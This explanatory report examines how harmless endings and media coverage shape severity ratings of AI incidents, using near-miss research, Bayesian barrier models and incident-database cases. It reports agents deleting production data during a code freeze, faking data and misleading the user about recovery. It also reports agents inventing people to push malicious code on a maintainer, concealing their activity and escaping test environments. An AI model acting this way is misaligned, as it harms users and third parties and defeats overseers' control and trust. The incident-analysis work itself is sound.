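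It is less certain how much a vivid near miss makes people careful than how much a harmless one makes them careless. In the 2015 hurricane experiment, salient damage only removed the drop in precautions that followed a harmless near miss. The experiment did not show that a frightening near miss leaves people more careful than hearing nothing would. Dillon describes the alarming details as counteracting the reassurance of a harmless outcome.

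Outside the laboratory, people do not always become complacent after a near miss. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, so some South Carolinians had evacuated for nothing. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one, as the premature evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions. The evacuees had already acted on one warning, though, so they may not be comparable to people who stay at home and escape unharmed.

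The wording of an incident record could matter just as it does in a hurricane story. "An engineer cancelled the command" and "the agent tried to delete the only live copy of the customer records, and an engineer noticed" can both be accurate descriptions of the same event, but a coder can learn what was at stake only from the second.

These results apply only partly to that case. Tinsley and colleagues count as near misses only good outcomes that depended on chance, and they exclude last-minute heroic rescues. An engineer cancelling a command at the last moment is closer to a rescue. People might find a rescue more reassuring than a lucky escape because it shows that somebody was paying attention, or more alarming because they can easily imagine that person looking away.

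### Airlines, spaceflight and hospitals

Participants in these experiments lose little by being wrong, but an airline that misreads a near miss can lose an aircraft. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied US commercial airlines using data from 1990 to 2007. They used Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events, with fixed effects to absorb lasting differences between airlines. This keeps an airline that has always been safe from appearing to have learned something new.

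Airlines improved after accidents, their own or another airline's. They also improved after near misses in which the possible danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of significant danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* adds that airlines learned from a near miss when it fell into a recognised category that people already knew had caused accidents.

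This fits the experiments, in which vivid details made people less reassured by a harmless ending. But airlines may also have less to act on after a near miss with no clear warning, and pressure from regulators may produce the improvement after a frightening one. Regression on past data cannot fully separate these explanations from a failure to recognise danger. If airlines do overlook near misses in unfamiliar categories, people could just as easily dismiss mishaps by software agents, which have a much shorter record of accidents than aircraft.

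The crash of Southwest Flight 1455 shows how a dangerous practice can come to look safe. On March 5, 2000, the Boeing 737 landed at Burbank, California, broke through a 14-foot metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". The approach had worked before, even though the runway was short for that aircraft, and investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer one. Madsen and colleagues treat this as a case of normalisation of deviance, in which a risky practice becomes routine because nothing bad seems to follow from it. Knowing about the crash also makes the earlier landings look more ominous than they may have looked at the time.

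Organisations can influence whether their staff notice near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study, co-authored by Madsen, of anomalies on NASA flights. People at NASA were more likely to recognise near misses when the agency emphasised a project's significance, and when its leaders stressed safety over other goals such as efficiency. This is evidence about whether people recognise a near miss, which they must do before they can rate its severity.

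Medicine has the same difficulty at the reporting stage. *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety* (Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson, 2015) reviews how hospitals might borrow methods from aviation. Hospitals make too little use of near misses, partly because staff don't report them and partly because the term lacks a clear definition. If a nurse notices a wrong dose before giving it, there is no injury to prompt questions later. The event enters the record only if the nurse considers it a near miss and takes the time to report it.

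What a hospital learns also depends on who reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They cite an emergency-room study in which reports from medical staff most often helped identify new incidents, while patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. They also warn that a voluntary system meant for learning will fail if the people who report fear a fine. A near miss is especially easy to keep quiet about because there is no victim to complain.

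By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Unlike a dose that was never given, a bird strike can leave physical evidence, such as a dent.

The medical evidence covers which events staff recognise and report. It does not establish how severely a doctor or nurse would rate an error that never reached the patient, or whether they would rate the same error as more severe if it had. Caplan and colleagues' reviewers judged only cases in which patients had been injured, so their results do not show how ratings differ between harmed and unharmed patients.

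### What a rational observer should conclude

Some reassurance after a near miss is reasonable. The system did something dangerous, which is evidence of higher risk, but something stopped it, which is evidence of lower risk. A simple model can combine the two.

Suppose a coding agent carries out many separate runs, and a permission check is the only barrier between a dangerous command and harm. The risk per run is the chance that the agent sends a dangerous command multiplied by the chance that the check fails to stop it. An observer knows neither chance exactly and describes each with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability.

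Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b). To update it, the observer adds the number of new events to a and the number of new non-events to b. Suppose that the observer starts with Beta(1, 999) for dangerous commands, which has an average of 1 in 1,000, and Beta(1, 9) for failures of the check, which has an average of 1 in 10. If the two are independent, the estimated risk per run is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.00010

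Now the agent completes 100 more runs. In one of them it sends a dangerous command, and the check stops it. The distribution for dangerous commands becomes Beta(2, 1098), with an average of 2/1,100. The distribution for failures of the check becomes Beta(1, 10), with an average of 1/11. The new estimate is

2/1,100 × 1/11 ≈ 0.00017

The estimated risk has risen by 65 percent, although nothing bad happened. Other results from the same 100 runs would have moved the estimate differently:

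| Result of the 100 runs | Chance of a dangerous command per run | Chance that the check fails | Risk of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the runs | 0.00100 | 0.100 | 0.000100 |
| No dangerous command | 0.00091 | 0.100 | 0.000091 |
| One dangerous command, stopped | 0.00182 | 0.091 | 0.000165 |
| One dangerous command, not stopped | 0.00182 | 0.182 | 0.000331 |

An observer who records only whether harm occurred would group the stopped command with the uneventful runs and lower the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made a similar mistake when they grouped the lucky manager with the successful one. An observer who counted the stopped command as a failure would instead get an estimate twice as high as it should be.

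The table also separates the system's risk per run from the potential harm of this one command, which a coder can easily confuse. The near miss raises the estimated risk per run because dangerous commands now seem more common. The potential harm of this command depends on the chance that the check would have failed once the agent had sent it, and the estimate of that chance falls slightly, from 0.100 to 0.091. Someone who feels reassured by the stop has noticed this small fall but missed the larger rise in risk per run.

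The result depends on what the observer already knew. If long experience had established the rate of dangerous commands at about 1 in 1,000, with Beta(100, 99900), and the check remained as uncertain as before, the same near miss would lower the estimated risk per run from 0.000100 to about 0.000092, because it would mainly be evidence that the check works. If long experience had instead established the check's failure rate, with Beta(100, 900), and the rate of dangerous commands remained uncertain, the estimate would rise to about 0.000182.

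The airlines' weak response to unfamiliar near misses could have been partly reasonable, at least where they already had a good idea of how often such events occurred. When people know that a kind of event has caused accidents, they know that the barriers against it can fail, so one more escape does little to change their view. But if they know little about the barriers, an escape is some evidence that the barriers work.

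Many successful stops justify a much lower estimate of the chance that the check fails. Suppose the agent completes 100,000 runs and sends 100 dangerous commands, and the check stops all of them. The estimated chance that the check fails falls from 1/10 to 1/110, or about 0.009. The rate of dangerous commands stays at 1 in 1,000, so the estimated risk per run falls to about 0.000009, one eleventh of its starting value.

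But the number of stops means little without the number of runs. If the agent had sent the same 100 dangerous commands, one in each of only 100 runs, the check's estimated failure rate would still be 0.009, but the risk per run would have risen to about 0.00083, more than eight times its starting value. The risk would have risen even though the check was more reliable than assumed, because the agent was far more dangerous.

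Real records run into this problem too. The Georgetown account of the airline research describes one month of ground-surveillance data from four airports. No taxiing aircraft collided, but the data include situations in which two aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
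| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions between aircraft, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. Georgetown University reports that aircraft came close to colliding 31 percent more often in Atlanta than in Minneapolis, but its own counts give Atlanta a slightly lower rate. Madsen and colleagues ask whether such figures mean that Atlanta has a greater risk of a collision or staff who are more skilled at handling aircraft close together.

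The counts cannot settle that question because they measure how often aircraft come close, not how often those encounters end in a crash. Forty escapes in forty near collisions are weaker evidence of skill than they may seem. If 1 in 14 such situations ended in a collision, independently of the others, a run of 40 escapes would still occur about 5 percent of the time. That collision rate would be intolerable in aviation, and one month's perfect record can't rule it out with much confidence.

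A record of only successes and failures leaves out near misses. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* warns that a programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy programme with one unusual failure. Suppose one programme has flown 50 missions with no losses but ten near misses, and another has flown 50 with one loss and no near misses. The first programme looks perfect if only losses are counted. But if each of its near misses had a 1 in 5 chance of destroying the spacecraft, the expected number of losses was two, and the programme was lucky to have none.

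The Beta model assumes that the observer sees every test of the barrier, including the ones it fails. That may be false for software. A permission check logs the commands it blocks, but a harmful command that gets through may look like ordinary work until somebody discovers the damage. A log could therefore show 100 stops and no failures even if some harmful commands got through. The model also assumes that past tests resemble future ones. A check that has stopped 100 commands to delete a database might not stop a command that overwrites the records one by one.

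### Luck, late rescue and a proven barrier

A coder who rates potential harm therefore needs to know what prevented the harm and how likely that is to prevent it again. Three invented cases show why. In each, the coding agent sends a command that would permanently delete the production database, the company has no usable backups, and the data survive. On the scale used earlier, a harmless ending rates 1 and permanent loss rates 4.

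| What saved the data | Evidence about the next time | Chance that the same command does harm | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck: the agent mistyped the database's name | The agent makes this slip in about 1 command in 100 | 0.99 | 3.97 |
| Late rescue: an engineer happened to look at the screen | Someone is watching for 2 hours in every 24 | 0.92 | 3.75 |
| Proven barrier: a permission check blocked the command | The check has blocked all 100 earlier commands of this kind | 0.009 | 1.03 |

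In all three cases the agent sent the same command and the company lost nothing, so a rating of realized harm would be 1. But the expected severities differ by almost three points on a five-point scale.

When harm is avoided by luck, the good outcome should hardly affect the estimate. The agent's typing error protected the database once, but it isn't a safeguard the company can rely on. The coder should consider what such a command would usually do, which here means treating the event as if the agent had spelled the name correctly.

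The late rescue is harder to judge because the engineer did something right and deserves credit for it. But one catch is weak evidence that the engineer would catch the next dangerous command. An observer who started with Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally likely, and knew only about that catch would put the chance of a miss at 1 in 3. A work schedule showing that the screen is unattended for 22 hours a day is much better evidence, and it raises the estimate to 11 in 12. If company rules required the engineer to approve every command, the approval step would be a barrier, and the coder could ask how many dangerous commands the engineer had refused and how many had slipped through.

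Evidence of a safeguard's reliability depends on how many times something has really tested it. A single stop lowers the estimated failure rate only from 0.100 to 0.091, so "the safeguard worked" is a weak basis for a low rating if this was its first real test. A long record of stops supports a low rating if the earlier commands were of the same kind and the company would have noticed any that got through.

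Incident records based on press reports seldom contain this information, and a company has a motive to describe a lucky escape as a safeguard that worked. When a report doesn't explain what stopped the harm, the coder should mark the cause of the escape as unknown rather than assume that a barrier held. A reliable barrier can also hide the fact that an agent is getting worse. Since the AI Incident Database normally leaves out events that a built-in safeguard stopped, the command that raised the estimated risk by 65 percent in the Beta example would probably never reach a coder.

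## How does a harmless ending affect ratings of halted agent mishaps?

A harmless ending can keep an agent's mishap out of the databases, even when the mishap deserves a high rating for potential harm. It can also change how a coder rates a mishap that is recorded. For AI agents, there is more evidence of the first effect than of the second.

### The near-harm rule

The AI Incident Database accepts some events that harmed nobody. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor define a near-harm event as one in which the AI system "helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm" and a factor independent of the system prevented it. That factor "should not simply be a built-in safeguard functioning as designed".

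In their examples, an event is near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A voice-cloning scam is also near harm if a bank employee stops the victim from sending money, provided that sources document both the scam and the intervention. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually a product error or an "issue", the database's category for hazards that have not yet led to a qualifying event.

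The rule is harder to apply to the coding agent that tries to delete a production database. An engineer who happens to see the command and cancels it resembles the worker who cuts the power, so the event is near harm. But Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include "human operators, and organizational workflows". If the company requires an engineer to approve every deletion, that engineer is arguably part of the system, and a refusal is a safeguard working as designed. An editor would need to know the engineer's duties to choose between these readings, and a news report may not describe them.

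A permission check inside the agent's own software is the clearest exclusion. The case is harder if a database server rejects the agent's command because the agent's account lacks the necessary rights. The server did not come with the agent, but Atherton and McGregor count databases among the possible parts of an AI system.

A backup works differently because it repairs the damage after the command has run. The company has lost its data for a while, and the editor must decide whether that loss was itself harm. The threshold is low enough that a corrected court filing or brief damage to someone's reputation may qualify, but ordinary inconvenience does not. A day without customer records would probably count as harm. If the company restored the data within a minute, the editor would have to ask whether the backup was part of the system. If it was a built-in rollback feature, the event would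 probably not qualify.

### What the rule keeps out

There is a good argument for the exclusion. Companies add permission checks because they expect agents to attempt things they shouldn't. If every blocked command counted as an incident, the few records of lost data and injured people would be hard to find. A reliable safeguard also means the potential harm was low, as with the well-tested permission check in the earlier example.

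However, the rule depends on where a barrier sits, while potential harm depends on how often the barrier fails. The two can come apart:

| Position of the barrier | The barrier rarely fails | The barrier often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the AI system | Event usually excluded, and little information lost | Event usually excluded, although the next one may do harm |
| Outside the AI system | Event included, although the danger was small | Event included, and the danger was real |

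The database loses the most information when an unreliable built-in check happens to work. Suppose one company's check blocks 7 of 10 dangerous commands and another's blocks 997 of 1,000. In both companies, three commands get through and do harm. If the press reports all six, the database has three records for each company and no record of the blocked commands. A reader can't tell that the first check fails 30 percent of the time and the second 0.3 percent.

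The rule also makes inclusion depend on events after the agent has acted. Two agents may send the same command with the same permissions, and the database may include one and omit the other because of what stopped them. Someone studying how agents behave would want both. Atherton and McGregor let editors depart from these default rules when a strict reading would make a record less accurate. An editor can also file a blocked command as an issue, but a severity scheme that covers only incidents would then miss it.

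### How outcomes enter the record

A newer catalogue shows how lopsided the public record is. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. They work at the software company Anaconda and disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The registry has no severity scale. It records whether harm was realized, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence, and separately how the event came to light:

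| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: somebody observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: something went wrong with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: somebody reported a vulnerability or threat | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

An agent that nearly deletes a database on its own initiative belongs among the safety failures. Only 5 of those 92 records lack realized harm, and some of the 5 may not be narrow escapes. Many of the 92 involve physical machines rather than software, but the pattern also holds for generative AI systems that acted themselves, where 34 of the registry's 38 safety failures involved realized harm.

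This imbalance arose before anyone rated severity, because the curators decided only whether a source documented a real consequence. Their definition of a safety failure doesn't explain the gap either, since it allows for near misses. An event enters the registry only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and the curators then find a source that supports it. A harmful failure is more likely to pass each step, because a customer who loses data has a reason to complain and a journalist has a story. As Kumar and colleagues put it, "controls that hold are seldom reported". Their search also drew on existing incident databases, which may have passed on the effects of rules like the near-harm rule.

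The 199 responsible disclosures suggest that many harmless events can be recorded when people have an established way to publish them. Security researchers routinely report flaws before anyone exploits them, and 197 of these disclosures involved no realized harm. Companies don't routinely publish the commands their agents almost carried out.

The registry cannot show how common near misses are. Let h be the share of harmful safety failures that become public and n the share of harmless ones. If the registry's counts reflect those shares, the true number of harmless failures for each harmful one is

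5/87 × h/n

If harmless and harmful failures are equally likely to become public, there is about one harmless failure for every 17 harmful ones. If harmful failures are 100 times as likely to become public, there are almost six harmless failures for each harmful one, and at 1,000 times there are 57. Nobody knows how likely either kind of AI agent failure is to become public. Near misses could be scarce because agents often work without barriers, or they could be very common. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail or how well controls work.

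The data look very different in a field that records near misses automatically. The month of ground surveillance at four American airports, described earlier, found 40 near collisions and no collisions. The ratio may differ for agents, but the airport counts did not depend on anyone deciding that a near collision was worth reporting.

If the public record of agent failures consists almost entirely of harmful ones, the average severity in that record will be higher than the average for agent failures in general. This is true even if a coder rates every record perfectly, because a rating method cannot correct for events the coder never sees.

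Recorded events often lack the facts needed to rate potential harm. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether any control worked. Kumar and colleagues also found too little information to analyse how much authority the agents had or whether the damage was reversible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that because the databases are voluntary, they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes while it works. A coder who can't see that text or the agent's permissions has little besides the ending to base a rating on.

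### Replit's deleted database

The best-known agent mishap of 2025 shows how a record can overstate an outcome. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, an online platform for building software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent made unauthorized changes during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to alter the live system, and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

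Gizmodo reported that the agent first told Lemkin he could not recover the database, but he later retrieved it himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that would also undo database changes. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the tool had backups and could restore a project with one click. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a review of what went wrong.

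The event therefore ended like the invented case in which backups restore the data, but the databases describe something closer to a permanent loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* (2025) has "Leading to Loss of Production Data" in its title and "significant data loss" in its description. It mentions recovery only to note that the agent's false claim delayed it. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss "permanent" and classes the event as an incident. Mistaking the loss for a permanent one could raise a realized-harm rating from 2 to 4 on the 1-to-5 scale used earlier.

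The error may have come from the agent. The OECD's software labels events within days, when reports still included the agent's claim that the data were gone. Whatever the cause, the recorded result is wrong, and learning the true one would properly lower the rating of realized harm. This differs from outcome bias, in which a coder gives too much weight to a known result.

Potential harm is harder to judge. The rollback feature existed before the agent sent the command, so the recovery is evidence of a working barrier and a fair reason to lower the estimate. But the feature was only useful to someone who knew about it and doubted the agent. Another customer might have believed the agent and rebuilt the database from scratch. Masad also said that his team was working to separate development databases from live ones, which suggests that little stood between the agent and the live data at the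 time.

The recovery does not change how badly the agent behaved. It ignored repeated instructions, produced fake data, and misinformed its user about whether he could undo the damage. Software classified the AI Incident Database's record under an MIT taxonomy, but the categories it assigned, such as "Lack of capability or robustness" and "Unintentional", do not measure how bad this behavior was.

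### An agent that a software maintainer stopped

In the summer of 2026, a more alarming incident did less damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents tried to solve a set challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

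In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. These facts matter more for judging the agent's conduct and how likely such behaviour is elsewhere than for judging what would have happened if the maintainer had approved the code.

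AISI rated its own events by their potential for harm and treated them together as a serious incident. It reported that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI held the logs and drew this distinction between a late rescue and a proven barrier itself, but most incident coders have no such account to work from.

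The AI Incident Database included the event, as its near-harm rule would suggest, since the maintainer had no connection to the AI system. The database's *Incident 1633* (2026) notes that AISI identified no real-world harm. Yet a standard sentence on the same page says the agents "harmed" software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users. Under the editorial guide, the field behind that sentence covers parties who were harmed or nearly harmed, but the public wording doesn't distinguish them, so a count of harmed parties based on such pages would include near misses.

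The OECD's monitor has at least two entries on the event. According to the machine-written text of the OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), the system "caused harm by attempting to introduce malicious code". This wording treats an attempt as a harm, which removes the distinction between an incident and a hazard. The entry also wrongly attributes the AI to a British government lab, which had only tested it. An earlier entry, the OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), refers instead to "attempts to cause harm".

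Knowing that the maintainer refused can also make the episode look more finished than it was. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Suppose that each new approach to a maintainer had an independent 5 percent chance of success. A single approach would probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A coder who rates the single refusal would assign much lower potential harm than one who asks what the agent would have done if AISI had not stopped the run.

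In response, AISI is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's out-of-scope actions as they happen, which could affect how the near-harm rule applies to the next case. In July, these measures could have stopped the agent before it reached the maintainer. A coder could then have called them a built-in safeguard working as designed, and the same attempt by the same model might not have counted as an incident. Testing would have been safer, but the public would have lost its evidence of what the agent tried to do.

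### Rating warning signs instead of harm

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy think tank, uses a scale on which a harmless ending has less influence. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, defines warning levels for how far AI systems are escaping human control. They depend on seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, manipulation and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and on how widely people observe them:

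| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
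| 5 | Control has broken down, with large-scale harm and few ways to contain it |

The definitions first mention harm at Level 4. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent cases at Level 2. One was the AISI case. In another, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The third was a group of Anthropic evaluations in which agents gained access to the systems of three organisations. In one run, Mythos 5 published a software package that ran on fifteen real computers whose owners had no connection to the test.

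A harmless ending did not keep IST from finding the AISI case the most concerning of the three. It was the only one without evidence of harm, but several warning signs converged in it. The cases differ in much more than their endings, though, so comparing them does not reveal what effect the ending had. For instance, the Anthropic model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, while the AISI agent set out to deceive a real person.

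IST's Level 2 rating is also less independent of the outcome than it looks. IST found three of its seven behaviours in the AISI case, and the agent had edited its activity to hide what it was doing. Both are features of Level 4. The event belongs at Level 4 if any one feature is enough. If all are required, it falls short partly because it did no measurable harm, and a successful attack by the same agent would have been closer to Level 4. It is unclear from IST's analysis which reading applies. The levels also describe how far a danger has spread, so a single grave event can be rated at a low level because it is rare.

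### Which way the bias should push

Evidence from other fields suggests that people who know a mishap ended harmlessly should usually rate its potential harm and the agent's conduct as less severe. Baron and Hershey's subjects judged the same decision more favourably after a good result, and Dillon and Tinsley's participants rated a manager who escaped failure by luck much like one who had succeeded. A rater who reads that an engineer cancelled an agent's command may likewise think the agent was never close to doing damage. This prediction is an inference, because the participants in those studies did not rate AI agents.

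The real cases neither confirm nor refute the prediction that a harmless ending lowers severity ratings. Errors in the descriptions of these cases overstate the harm: a recovered database is described as permanently lost, and an attempted attack as a harm that occurred. But nobody rated these events without knowing how they ended, so there are no ratings to compare against. The public also mostly hears about halted mishaps that somebody found alarming. If people dismissed many others because they ended harmlessly, that would be the predicted bias, but it would leave no record.

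A harmless ending could push ratings up in some circumstances, such as when the story is vivid. Invented people pressuring a real maintainer are easier to picture than a rejected command. Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions, but it is again an inference that this would raise a coder's severity score.

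The one-sided record could raise ratings. A coder who learns from public cases that agent failures nearly always do harm might apply that rate to a command that somebody stopped. In the earlier example, the chances of cancellation, restoration and permanent loss were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an expected severity of 1.6. If the coder instead put them at 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25, the expected severity of the same command would rise to 2.45. This example assumes that coders reason this way, which nobody has shown.

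Bad conduct may have a similar effect. An agent that lies to its user or invents people to deceive a stranger is disturbing whatever it achieves, and a coder with only one severity field can record that judgment only there. A high score for the AISI case could therefore reflect its potential harm, the agent's deception or both, and the score alone would not show which. IST observed that commentary on the 2026 incidents had tended either to be alarmist or to play them down. People may have disagreed partly because they interpreted the same harmless ending differently and partly because they were rating different things.

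## How does media attention affect ratings of viral chatbot outputs?

When a chatbot gives a bizarre or hateful answer, a user may post a screenshot that thousands of people share and newspapers cover. A public database may soon record the incident even though nobody can point to much harm, while a dangerous agent mishap that somebody stopped may never be recorded.

Media attention influences which events enter an incident database, which is a selection effect. It may also lead coders to rate an event as more severe than they would have without the coverage, which is rating bias. Using better coders cannot correct the selection effect, nor can searching more widely for events correct rating bias.

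The way a database selects incidents can also hide rating bias. Suppose chatbots make 1,000 errors, of which 100 do serious harm and 100 go viral. If harm and virality are unrelated, about 10 errors do both. A database that includes every harmful or viral error would then have 190 records. Only 10 of the 100 viral records would involve serious harm, compared with all 90 of the others. Viral records would therefore have lower severity scores on average, even if coders added a point to each one. In practice, serious harm also attracts coverage, which pushes the correlation the other way. A simple correlation between press coverage and severity scores is therefore weak evidence about whether coverage influences coders.

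### Which outputs enter a database

The selection effect is probably strong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a public database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions.

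Small advantages at each of the six filters multiply. If one kind of event has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter, about 53 percent of those events enter the database. If another kind has a 50 percent chance each time, fewer than 2 percent do. Mengesha and colleagues' example of an event that is very likely to get in is a shocking output from an American chatbot that goes viral and draws a company statement. Their example of an unlikely one is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes, where no journalist takes an interest and the company eventually replaces the system.

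Media coverage also affects which events reach the AI Incident Database. Most contributors read an article and then submit it, so an event without an article is unlikely to be included. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

### Three viral outputs

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini was answering a Michigan student's questions about ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and told him to die. The student was "deeply shaken" and scared, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*.

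Six months earlier, Google had started adding AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results. The summaries told some users who asked how to make cheese stick to pizza that they could use "non-toxic glue", and another answer recommended eating a rock a day. BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported that people widely mocked the answers online and that a Google spokesperson called them "isolated examples".

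The third case is more serious. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and endorsed Holocaust-like violence in public replies. X deleted some of the posts. The AI Incident Database has one record for each case:

| Case | Record | Attached reports | Effect that the record or its sources describe | Severity rating on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
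| Gemini tells a student to die | AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* | 2 | One user shaken and scared | None |
| AI Overviews suggest glue on pizza | AI Incident Database's *Incident 693* | 7 | Wrong and sometimes unsafe advice shown to users | None |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146* | 34 | Public hate speech, some of it aimed at users with Jewish surnames | None |

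The classifications on these pages cover the type of risk, its cause, its timing and whether it was intentional, but not its severity. The MIT tracker rates the severity of the database's incidents in a separate interactive tool, so the three pages give a count of the coverage but no severity score to compare it with.

The number of reports is a rough measure of attention because it depends on what contributors chose to submit. The seven reports attached to that record do not include the BBC article about the search errors, and one of them is about a different mistake, in a Google video-search demonstration. The 34 reports on Grok include opinion columns, a round-up of late-night comedy and what appears to be the same New York Times essay twice, the second time in machine translation.

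The number of reports about an incident does not match how much harm it caused. Among the older incidents listed on the pages for the Gemini and Grok cases, a security robot that ended up in a fountain has 29 reports, and one that rolled over a child has 27. An incident in which small wording changes let false claims about COVID-19 and voting get past Facebook's fact checks has one.

Media attention may also affect which chatbot errors get recorded as incidents. Under Atherton and McGregor's near-harm rule, the advice to put glue on pizza would hardly count as an incident by itself unless somebody had relied on it. The record also covers other errors, including misleading health advice, and editors created it more than two years before the current guide. But the pizza advice made the headlines, and the record might not exist without it.

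The three cases cannot show that media coverage raised severity ratings, because all of them went viral and there is no comparable output that stayed obscure. They also differ in gravity, so it would be reasonable to rate Grok's case higher than the pizza advice even without any press. They do show that an event can receive many reports while the documented harm stays small.

### How coverage could raise a rating

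One proposed cause of rating bias is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A coder who has read a dozen articles about Grok may overestimate how often chatbots produce such posts or how likely the next one is to lead to violence. This would raise the probabilities of the worst outcomes in the formula for expected severity. It should affect ratings of potential harm most, since those depend on the coder's sense of what usually happens. This is a prediction for AI incidents, and testing it would require coders with different exposure to the coverage to rate the same record.

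A second proposed cause is social as well as psychological. According to the social amplification of risk framework, which risk perception researchers developed in the late 1980s, people mostly learn of a danger through journalists, campaigners, officials and friends. Each of them passes on some details and drops others, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People's reactions then have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits or new rules.

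These later consequences can affect a rating of the original event. After Grok produced insults against Turkey's president, prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation. The OECD monitor labels each article as well as each event, and its software classed the article on this investigation as an AI incident because the chatbot had "directly led to harm and legal consequences", according to the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025). A coder may reasonably record an investigation as a real consequence, but it also depends on who noticed the posts and which country's law applied. If a coder adds such consequences to the score, an insult that nobody noticed will rate lower than an identical one that reached a prosecutor.

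The same confusion could arise with the search errors. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024), one of the articles attached to the record, describes them as "giving a black eye to Google". The AI Incident Database counts damage to reputation as harm, so a coder could read that phrase as evidence of harm to the company, even though that harm would come almost entirely from the coverage.

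The third proposed cause is the wording of the sources. Journalists described Grok's posts in very different tones. The New York Times wrote that the chatbot "Shares Antisemitic Posts on X", Wired wrote that it was "Spewing Antisemitic Garbage", and an MSNBC column said that Musk had "created an AI monster". A coder who starts from the MSNBC headline may give a higher score than one who starts from the Times headline. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to let a source's headline or rhetoric decide what a record covers, which suggests that they consider the risk real.

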